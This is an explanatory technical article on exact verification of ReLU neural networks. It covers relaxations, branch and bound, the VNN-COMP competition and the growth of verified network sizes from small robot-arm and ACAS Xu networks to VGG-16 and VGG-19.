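# How large a neural network can be exactly verified, and how that limit has grown

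## What does it mean to verify a network exactly, and how is its size measured?

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, or to find an input on which it doesn't. Testing a network on a large sample of inputs cannot provide such a proof, because the possible inputs are effectively infinite. Liu, Strong and colleagues point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that a network that does well on the sample may still fail on other inputs. For example, a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can change the class that a network assigns to it, which is a serious problem if the network helps to steer a car or an aircraft.

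Programs that verify networks are called verifiers. Some use approximations and sometimes give no answer, but an exact verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. In 2017, exact verifiers were used on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each and advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Exact verifiers have since settled some properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. How much progress that is depends heavily on what one counts, because a verifier may settle one property in seconds and run out of time on another property of the same network.

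### Networks and properties

The networks are mostly feedforward networks, which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. In most of the networks verified so far, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each of these units is a neuron, and the weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets the parameters, and verification then treats the network as a fixed function.

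A network small enough to check by hand already shows most of the difficulty:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The network has one input, one layer of three ReLUs and one output. Its graph is a tent. The output y is zero up to x = −1, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 1 and stays there. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear. Once we know which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, the network's output is given by a linear formula.

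A property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, call these the pre-condition and the post-condition. For the tent, let the allowed inputs be all x from −2 to 2 and the condition be y ≤ 1.5. This property holds with a margin of 0.5, since y never exceeds 1. A program must reach the same conclusion from the weights rather than from a graph.

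Verifiers are most often asked to check a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if it assigns the same class, t, to that image and to every image made by changing each input value by at most ε, the perturbation radius. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) express this requirement as a margin, the score for t minus the highest score for any other class, which must stay above zero for all of these images.

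Other properties come from the network's task. One ACAS Xu property requires that, when an intruding aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, neither of the two strong turns ranks as the worst option. Database designers want a bound on the error of a network that predicts where a record is stored, and control engineers want a safety guarantee for every state a machine can be in. A proof covers only the stated property, so proving that a network gives the same label to one photograph and its near neighbours does not prove anything about a different photograph.

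### Sound, complete and decided

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete, or exact, if it is sound and, given unlimited time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the network violates the property. Beyond soundness, Liu and colleagues require that a complete verifier never answer "unknown", never falsely report a violation, and finish in finitely many steps. An incomplete verifier is also sound, so its proofs are just as valid, but it may answer "unknown".

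Attack programs search directly for counterexamples. Finding one proves that the network violates the property, but Brix and colleagues note that a failed search implies nothing about whether the property holds.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. In practice, results are therefore counted by instance, meaning one network, one property and one time limit. A verifier has decided an instance when it finds a proof or a valid counterexample within the limit, and only decided instances can set a record. Results therefore depend on the time limit and the hardware. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), for example, solvers had two hours for most properties, on a single processor core with 20 GB of memory. A solver that returned an invalid counterexample got no credit, even if the property was false.

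A complete verifier can still run out of time in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of the leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%, although the classifiers had gone through certified training, which makes a network easier to prove robust. On the worst of the six networks, the figure was 14%. In principle, α,β-CROWN would eventually settle the remaining questions, but a timeout doesn't show how much longer that would take.

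### Bounds, relaxations and splits

The simplest way to try to prove y ≤ 1.5 without plotting y is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds on each quantity in the network from the bounds on its inputs. For x between −2 and 2, the ReLU inputs x + 1, x and x − 1 lie in [−1, 3], [−2, 2] and [−3, 1], so the ReLU outputs lie in [0, 3], [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The largest y compatible with these ranges is 3 − 2·0 + 1 = 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, because it combines the highest value of ReLU(x + 1), which occurs only at x = 2, with the lowest value of ReLU(x), which occurs only when x ≤ 0.

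The ranges do show which ReLUs make verification hard. A ReLU is active if its input is always positive, so it passes the input on unchanged, and inactive if its input is never positive, so it always gives zero. Either way it is linear and adds no difficulty for the verifier. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the remaining ReLUs, whose bounds allow both positive and non-positive inputs, "unstable". In the tent, all three ReLUs are unstable.

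A relaxation replaces each unstable ReLU by a simpler set that contains everything the ReLU can do. If the input z runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the output lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and on or above both 0 and z. These lines enclose a triangle. For the tent, the upper lines are ReLU(x + 1) ≤ 3(x + 2)/4 and ReLU(x − 1) ≤ (x + 2)/4, which add up to x + 2, and so

y ≤ (x + 2) − 2 max(0, x) ≤ 2.

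That bound is much better than 4 but still too high. The relaxation allows y = 2 at x = 0, but the network actually outputs y = 1 there. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) call this a false alarm in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*.

For speed, many verifiers keep only one lower line per unstable ReLU, αz with α between 0 and 1, and pass these linear bounds through the network layer by layer, a method called bound propagation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) has the verifier optimise α, and the tent example shows why this helps. The bound on y becomes 2 + 2|1 − 2α|, which is 4 again when α is 0 or 1 and falls to 2 only when α = 1/2.

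Branch and bound gets rid of false alarms by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Here the natural split is at x = 0, where the middle ReLU's input changes sign.

- For x from −2 to 0, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) are both zero. Only ReLU(x + 1) is unstable, and its input now runs from −1 to 1, which gives y ≤ (x + 2)/2 ≤ 1.
- For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(x + 1) is x + 1. Only ReLU(x − 1) is unstable, with the upper line x/2, which gives y ≤ (x + 1) − 2x + x/2 = 1 − x/2 ≤ 1.

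The output stays below 1.5 in both cases, which together cover every allowed input, so the property holds. The proof took three rounds of bounding, one for the original problem and one for each half. If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, no amount of splitting would have proved it, and running the network at x = 0 would have given a counterexample.

A verifier that enumerated the on/off patterns of the three unstable ReLUs would have faced 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. Only four of them can occur, but finding that out also takes computation. In general, U unstable ReLUs allow up to 2^U patterns, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) concludes that every neuron a verifier can stabilise halves the worst case. Thirty unstable neurons allow up to about a billion patterns, and three hundred allow up to about 10^90. The split at x = 0 worked well because it settled the middle ReLU and also stabilised one of its neighbours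 on each side of the split.

A verifier can also split the input range instead of splitting on neurons. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a complete algorithm that uses only interval arithmetic and repeated halving of the input range. On the tent, this proves y ≤ 1.5 in nine rounds of bounding, compared with three for the triangle relaxation. However, an algorithm that is complete in principle can still fail to prove a true bound. On a piece [0, h] the interval bound is 1 + h, so proving y ≤ 1.01 requires a piece next to zero no wider than 0.01, and no amount of halving proves y ≤ 1, which is also true. Splitting on the middle ReLU gives a bound of exactly 1 and proves it immediately. Halving also scales poorly with the number of inputs, because halving each of n input ranges once produces 2^n pieces.

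Probably no method can avoid this kind of growth on every network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, translates a logical formula of m clauses, each with three terms, into a network with a single hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Over inputs between 0 and 1, the network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false leaves unsatisfied. An exact verifier for such networks could therefore tell whether some assignment satisfies the whole formula, which is an NP-hard problem. Soltanalian also shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty. If a complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on noisy versions of every network, randomised programs could solve all of NP in polynomial time, contrary to a standard assumption. The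 theorem is about worst cases and does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, so their difficulty has to be tested by running verifiers on them.

### Six measures of size

Researchers usually report the size of a verified network as its number of parameters, but they also use at least five other measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Value for the tent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Memory for the network, and roughly the work of one round of bounding | 10, zeros included |
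| ReLUs | The most on/off choices that any property could leave open | 3 |
| Unstable neurons | The choices that this property does leave open | 3 |
| Layers | How many times the error of one relaxation feeds into the next | 1 hidden layer |
| Effective input dimension | How many input values the property allows to vary | 1 |
| Perturbation radius | How far each of them may vary | 2, around x = 0 |

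The numbers of parameters, ReLUs and layers depend only on the network. They are easy to look up, which is presumably why they are popular. They affect how much computation each step takes, but they are imperfect measures of it. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image classifiers, applies the same few weights at every position of the image, so it can have few parameters but many ReLUs. Depth doesn't reliably indicate difficulty either, since Soltanalian's hard networks have only one hidden layer.

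The other measures depend on the property. If the tent's inputs are limited to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, x + 1 is always positive and x − 1 is always negative, so only the middle ReLU is unstable. The triangle relaxation then gives the exact maximum, 1, without any splits, although the network still has ten parameters. The properties for VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, also vary widely, from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. A claim that a verifier has decided a property of VGG-16 could refer to either.

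The number of unstable neurons, U, reflects the difficulty of verification more closely than the other measures, because it is the exponent in 2^U. But it depends partly on the verifier, since tighter bounds leave fewer neurons unstable. 2^U is also a worst-case figure, and a good choice of splits may settle most of the neurons early.

The perturbation radius is a fair guide to difficulty only within one network, where a larger radius includes all the inputs of a smaller one and so can only add unstable neurons. In the run of 60,000 questions, one architecture trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, timed out on 658 of 10,000 questions at a radius of 2/255 but on only 134 at 8/255. Each radius had its own trained network, and the training evidently mattered more than the radius.

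None of the six numbers reflects the margin, although the tent with y ≤ 1.01 is far harder for interval arithmetic than the tent with y ≤ 1.5. Troxell and colleagues argue more broadly that coarse factors such as architecture and input dimension are not enough to tell whether loose relaxations or a complicated local shape of the function is limiting a verifier. They propose describing each instance by a "Difficulty Profile", a set of quantities that can be estimated for that instance.

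### How the yearly competition works

Most of the comparable evidence comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. In the first edition, teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so the results could not be compared. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal cost. In 2026 a team could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, or one of two with fewer processors and a single graphics card. The same types of machine cost about three dollars an hour in 2022, according to Brix and colleagues.

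All tools read the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and the property in VNN-LIB, a small language for stating constraints on inputs and outputs. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property. For the tent, this would be an x between −2 and 2 with y above 1.5, and the answer "unsat" (no such x exists) would mean that the property holds. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the original version had no formal syntax, so solvers adopted incompatible variants. Their revision specifies the grammar and lets one query refer to several networks. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the properties for every benchmark were available in the new version.

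A benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes it sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits may total at most six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. The organisers do not enforce this strictly. Of the 30 benchmarks in 2026, one had limits totalling 15 hours and another 11.5. Under the six-hour rule, the ACAS Xu networks get 116 seconds per instance, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. A tool that needs time to start up gets that much extra time.

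Teams may tune their tools to each benchmark. To prevent memorisation, they must fix their settings before the final test instances become public, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The results therefore show how well a verifier performs when its own developers tune it, which may be much better than a newcomer would achieve with it.

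A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participating teams vote for, and the rest form an extended track with its own ranking.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the benchmarks. A benchmark of 12 instances on small control networks therefore counts as much as one of 1,080 instances on sentence classifiers, or as the VGG-16 benchmark. This means a tool can climb the ranking without deciding any property of a larger network than before. An instance that times out in the competition might also still be decided with more time, since six hours on one of these machines cost less than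 twenty dollars at 2022 prices.

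## How large were the first networks decided exactly, up to 2020?

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, proved a safety property of a network with three hidden neurons and 25 parameters. To their knowledge, nobody had tried to verify a learned function of this kind before. The network predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The property is that the predicted position stays within a set limit for every allowed combination of angles.

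The hidden neurons apply the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. No algorithm can decide every statement about formulas that contain such functions, so Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the curve in a row of boxes of width p. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so boxes of height p/4 contain it. A solver then searched the boxed version of the network for a violation. If the solver found none, the real network was safe too. Otherwise, the program tried the violating input on the real network, and after a false alarm it narrowed the boxes by a factor of 1.1 and started again.

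All the positions in the training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. The program took 6.2 seconds and 11 rounds to prove that the network never predicts a position beyond 0.575 metres. It took 6.9 seconds to find joint angles for which the network predicts a position beyond 0.55 metres.

This method cannot always reach an answer. The boxes always leave some room around the curve, so if the largest prediction exactly equals the limit, the false alarms may never stop. Narrower boxes also take longer to check. For a limit of 0.65 metres, one check took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

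ReLU networks avoid the first problem because they have a finite number of linear cases, but progress was slow. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) mentions a 26-node control network that was still a challenge for one of the best solvers of 2015.

### Planet and a small digit classifier

Ehlers's verifier, Planet, combines two older kinds of solver. A satisfiability solver, which searches for true/false values that make a logical formula true, chooses whether each ReLU is active or inactive. A linear programming solver, which handles linear constraints on real numbers, checks whether the triangle relaxation still allows a violation under the choices made so far. If it doesn't, Planet finds the few choices that caused the conflict and rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Planet also handles max-pooling units, which output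 the largest of several inputs and are common in image classifiers.

The largest test of Planet, Ehlers's verifier, was a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has 18 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, and 48 max-pooling units, each with 16 inputs that could be the largest. This allows up to 16^48 × 2^18 combinations, or about 10^63. The layer sizes imply about 530 parameters. Ehlers took an image of a 3 and asked whether the network could mistake it for a 4 if every pixel except those near the border could change by up to 8% of the intensity range. Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds on a laptop processor to prove that this was impossible. With changes of up to 12%, Planet had no answer after four hours.

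Another test shows how much the difficulty depends on the margin. Keeping the network and the allowed inputs the same, Ehlers used Planet to search for any image that the network scores as a 2 by a given margin over every other digit. Planet found an image with a margin of 20 in under five minutes and one with a margin of 30 in 33 minutes. It also proved in under five minutes that no image has a margin of 50. For a margin of 35, it ran out of time after four hours.

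### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

A few months before Planet, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that puts off splitting a ReLU into cases for as long as it can. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints, which starts with values that satisfy all the equations but may lie outside their allowed ranges, and repairs them one by one. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs these violations in the same way as out-of-range values.

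Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero.

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The sum must still be correct, so the output of the first ReLU rises to 0.5.
3. The input of that ReLU is still 0, which is inconsistent with its output, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
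4. This makes x equal to 0.5. The other ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, as it should.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex found it without splitting any ReLU into separate active and inactive cases.

On larger networks, one repair often undoes another. After repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits it into its two cases. It also keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, which can settle other ReLUs without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

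Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a table that listed the right advice for each situation, but its size, more than 2 GB, was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The networks that replace the table take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one of five previous advisories combined with one of nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the lowest score marks the best advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, which gives 13,305 parameters if the layers are equal in size.

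Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times below are totals for all the networks that they tested on a property.

| | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 4.6 days |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
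| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: same requirement | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
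| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away, a different network: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex decided 166 of 171 instances in about ten days of computing. Property 4 took about five minutes per network on average, while property 6 took two days on a single network of the same size. The size of the input region explains part of this difference. Properties 3 and 4 cover a narrow range of distances and angles, but property 7, which Reluplex could not finish, covers every direction and heading and nearly all distances and speeds. In a separate test of local robustness around one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 to four hours at a radius of 0.1.

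The violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Before these runs, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three within the four-hour limit, and none of the others solved more than two. This looked like strong evidence that verifying neural networks required a specialised solver.

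### Mixed-integer programming and 100,000 ReLUs

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) soon contradicted that conclusion. Its method used Gurobi itself and was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an input that makes a small digit classifier err. The final version appeared at ICLR in 2019.

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input z, which lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and output h. Tjeng and colleagues describe it with four inequalities and one binary variable, a, which must be 0 or 1:

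- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 0, then h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u·a force h = 0, and h ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If a is 1, then h ≥ z and h ≤ z − l(1 − a) force h = z, and h ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly when a must be 0 or 1. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle relaxation instead. In the tent network at x = 0, the relaxation allows the two outer ReLUs to output 1.5 and 0.5, which causes the false alarm of y = 2. With a binary a for each ReLU, they must output 1 and 0, and y is 1.

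The solver relaxes all the binary variables and then fixes them one at a time as needed, which is again branch and bound. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, so good bounds l and u make the program smaller as well as tighter. Tjeng and colleagues compute these bounds by progressive bound tightening. They start with interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose, and solve a linear program for a better bound only if interval arithmetic doesn't show that the ReLU is stable. On one digit classifier, this cut the time spent on bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image.

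The tightness of the bounds in the encoding mattered far more. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced each ReLU's bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the mean time per image on the same classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes. Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi a still looser encoding, with one very large constant for every ReLU, which probably explains much of its poor performance in their comparison. Ehlers had similarly found that Gurobi, once given the linear constraints that Planet computes, was slightly faster than Planet on most of 500 questions about vehicle collisions.

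Tjeng and colleagues then tested local robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They let every pixel vary and limited the main search to 20 minutes per image. The figures for unstable ReLUs are averages over the images.

| Network | Training | Radius | ReLUs | Unstable | Mean time | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Certified | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
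| MNIST, large convolutional | Certified | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Certified | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Certified | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22 s | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Certified | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 0.31% |

Adversarial training trains the network on altered images that an attack program has found, while certified training reduces a proven upper bound on the network's worst error. The residual network, whose shortcut connections let values skip layers, is the basis for the claim of more than 100,000 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues describe this as several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before.

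The claim is correct, but the search was much smaller than one might expect from the number. On average, the bounds proved 98% of the residual network's ReLUs stable, so only 1,906 needed a binary variable. For 95% of the images, the solver examined at most three cases. The network with 500 ReLUs was much harder to verify because more than half of its ReLUs were unstable.

The residual network is also a poor classifier. It misclassifies 73% of the 10,000 test images, and each of these counts as a counterexample without any alteration. The verifier therefore only had to check robustness on the other 2,700 or so. It proved the network robust on about 2,240 of these, found counterexamples for about 436 and left 31 undecided.

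Every network in the table was trained for robustness. The only two networks in the study trained without it were digit classifiers with 40 and 60 ReLUs. The results therefore provide little evidence about the largest ordinary image classifier that could have been verified exactly.

The result for the small MNIST network with certified training is perhaps more important. The verifier decided all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processor cores and found that the network can fail on 4.38% of them within a radius of 0.1. This was the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier. A strong attack program had found counterexamples for only 4.11%. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 0.4, the attack found counterexamples for 39% of images and the exact figure was 49%, so the attack missed almost a thousand vulnerable images.

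Tjeng and colleagues also made one of the hard networks, the one with 500 ReLUs, easier to verify after training. They set 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The share of images that timed out fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, while the error on unaltered images hardly changed.

Their approach is still in use. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN now relies mainly on branch and bound on graphics cards but still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

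### VGG-16 and VGG-19 along a single line

In 2020, exact analysis reached far larger networks. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, analysed VGG-16 and VGG-19, which classify colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. *NNV* (2020), which describes the tool they used, reports that these networks have more than 100 million parameters. The standard layer sizes imply about 13.6 million ReLUs for VGG-16 and 14.9 million for VGG-19.

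An ImageStar represents an infinite set of images. It consists of a central image, other images that can be added to it in varying amounts, and linear constraints on those amounts. A convolutional layer's effect on an ImageStar can be computed exactly and quickly, and the result is another ImageStar. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the exact method splits the set into two ImageStars, one for each case. It splits the set in the same way at a max-pooling unit if more than one of the unit's inputs could be the largest. The final collection of ImageStars describes every output the network can produce. An over-approximate method uses the triangle relaxation instead of splitting.

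The sets of images for the VGG networks were extremely small. Tran and colleagues took a photograph of a bell pepper and used an attack program to find an altered version that the network misclassifies. They then drew a straight line from the original to the altered photograph and analyzed the network on a short piece of it, such as one starting 95% of the way along. Each piece was one or two ten-millionths of the line's length. Many pixels may change along such a line, but they all change together in fixed proportions, so the effective input dimension was 1.

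Exact results exist for one photograph, with six starting points and two lengths, which makes 12 properties for each network. For VGG-16, the exact method proved all 12 in 64 to 68 seconds each. For VGG-19, it proved eight and found counterexamples to the other four, including an image that the network classifies as a strawberry. Each VGG-19 property took between 67 seconds and half an hour. The over-approximate method also proved the 20 true properties but returned "unknown" for the four false ones.

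The larger experiment, on 20 photographs, used only over-approximate methods. They proved robustness for 85% of the photographs on VGG-16 and for 95% to 100% on VGG-19, and left the rest undecided. In tests on MNIST networks, an average of 15 to 25 pixels per image could vary independently, but these results also came from over-approximate methods.

On VGG-16, the exact method took only about four seconds longer than the over-approximate one, which suggests that very few of the 13.6 million ReLUs, if any, needed a split. Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set matters most, and that all methods, including their own, scale to large networks only when this set is small. They estimate that 100 splits in the first ReLU layer of VGG-19 would require about 2.4 GB of memory for a single over-approximate set.

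### The early records side by side

Between Reluplex and the ImageStar results, the largest network decided exactly grew about ten-thousandfold, from 13,000 parameters to 144 million. Over the same three years, the number of inputs that could vary independently fell from five to one. Only Tjeng and colleagues combined a large network with thousands of free inputs, and they relied on training that had made most of the ReLUs stable. The parameter counts in the table are calculated from the layer sizes, and the residual network's count is approximate.

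| Year | Method | Network | ReLUs | Parameters | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Pulina and Tacchella: boxes around the curve | Robot arm | None (3 logistic neurons) | 25 | Prediction within 0.575 m for all joint angles | 6.2 s |
| 2017 | Ehlers: Planet | MNIST | 18, plus 48 max-pooling units | 530 | A 3 not mistaken for a 4, most pixels ±8% | 1 min 47 s |
| 2017 | Katz and colleagues: Reluplex | ACAS Xu, 45 networks | 300 each | 13,000 each | Ten properties, up to five free inputs | About 5 min to 2 days per network, 5 of 171 unfinished |
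| 2019 | Tjeng and colleagues: mixed-integer program | MNIST, small convolutional | 4,804 | 166,000 | Robustness, 784 free inputs, radius 0.1 | 3.5 s on average, all decided |
| 2019 | Tjeng and colleagues: mixed-integer program | CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 4 million | Robustness, 3,072 free inputs, radius 8/255 | 15 s on average, 0.31% undecided |
| 2020 | Tran and colleagues: exact ImageStars | VGG-16 | 13.6 million | 138 million | Robustness along a tiny line segment | 64 to 68 s |
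| 2020 | Tran and colleagues: exact ImageStars | VGG-19 | 14.9 million | 144 million | Robustness along a tiny line segment | 67 s to 30 min |

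## Which changes in method made larger networks decidable?

The running time of a branch-and-bound verifier is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time it spends on each. Nearly every change in method since 2017 has reduced one of these, often by increasing the other.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and Planet, which look like satisfiability solvers, are both forms of branch and bound. Each has a strategy for picking the next subproblem, a rule for splitting it and a method for bounding the pieces. The two verifiers split ReLUs the same way but bound them differently. For an unstable ReLU with inputs between l and u, Reluplex's relaxation requires only that the output be at most u, whereas Planet uses the triangle relaxation. For the tent network, y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x)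 + ReLU(x − 1) with x from −2 to 2, Reluplex's relaxation gives y ≤ 4 and Planet's gives y ≤ 2.

Each part of a verifier can be improved separately. Planet computes its triangles once, at the start. Bunel and colleagues recomputed them after every split, because a smaller region gives tighter bounds l and u. They also split the range of an input instead of a ReLU, and chose which input to split by computing a quick, rough bound for every possible split. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, using one core of an Intel i7-5930K processor, their best version decided 98.4% within an hour. Reluplex decided 79.3% in two hours, a share their version reached in about a hundredth of the time.

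It did so even though it was slow on each subproblem. On a sample of 20 properties, it took 1.8 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but it needed far fewer subproblems. The careful choice of input alone reduced their number about tenfold.

Splitting inputs is practical for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not for an image with thousands. For convolutional networks, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* therefore returned to splitting ReLUs, using a rule called BaBSR that quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. This worked on networks where earlier methods often failed. But computing each bound still required a linear programming solver, which took seconds even on networks with a few thousand ReLUs.

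### Bounding a network with straight lines

Linear bound propagation avoids the solver. Let m be the margin, which must not fall below zero. For the property y ≤ 1.5, m = 1.5 − y. The verifier works back from the output towards the input, keeping a linear lower bound on m at every step.

Suppose the expression contains the output h of an unstable ReLU, whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Two straight lines enclose h:

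αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

If h has a positive coefficient, the verifier replaces it with the lower line, and if the coefficient is negative, with the upper line. Either way, the new expression is still a lower bound on m. In the tent, the first and third ReLUs have negative coefficients in m, and their upper lines add up to x + 2. The middle ReLU has a coefficient of +2, and its lower line is αx. This gives

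m ≥ 1.5 − (x + 2) + 2αx = −0.5 + (2α − 1)x

The best choice is again α = 1/2, which gives m ≥ −0.5, or y ≤ 2.

In a deeper network, x would itself be a weighted sum of ReLU outputs from the layer before. The verifier would substitute that sum, collect the coefficients and apply the same rule again, until only the network's inputs remain. In matrix form, if k is the row of coefficients on one layer's ReLU outputs, the row for the layer before is kDW. Here W is the matrix of weights between the two layers, and D is a diagonal matrix of slopes: 1 for an active ReLU, 0 for an inactive one, and α or u/(u − l) for an unstable one. The constants add up separately to a number c. If each input may differ by at most ε from its value in the original image x₀, the final bound is

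k·x₀ + c − ε(|k₁| + |k₂| + …)

so the last step needs no solver either.

This procedure suits graphics cards because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and a verifier can process many subproblems in one batch. Linear programming solvers usually run on ordinary processors and are hard to parallelise. The verifier can also tighten the bound by adjusting the slopes with a few steps of gradient ascent. It can stop at any time because every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

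The lines require l and u for every ReLU. To find them, the verifier treats each neuron in turn as the output and runs a backward pass from it. One bound on m can therefore require thousands of intermediate bounds.

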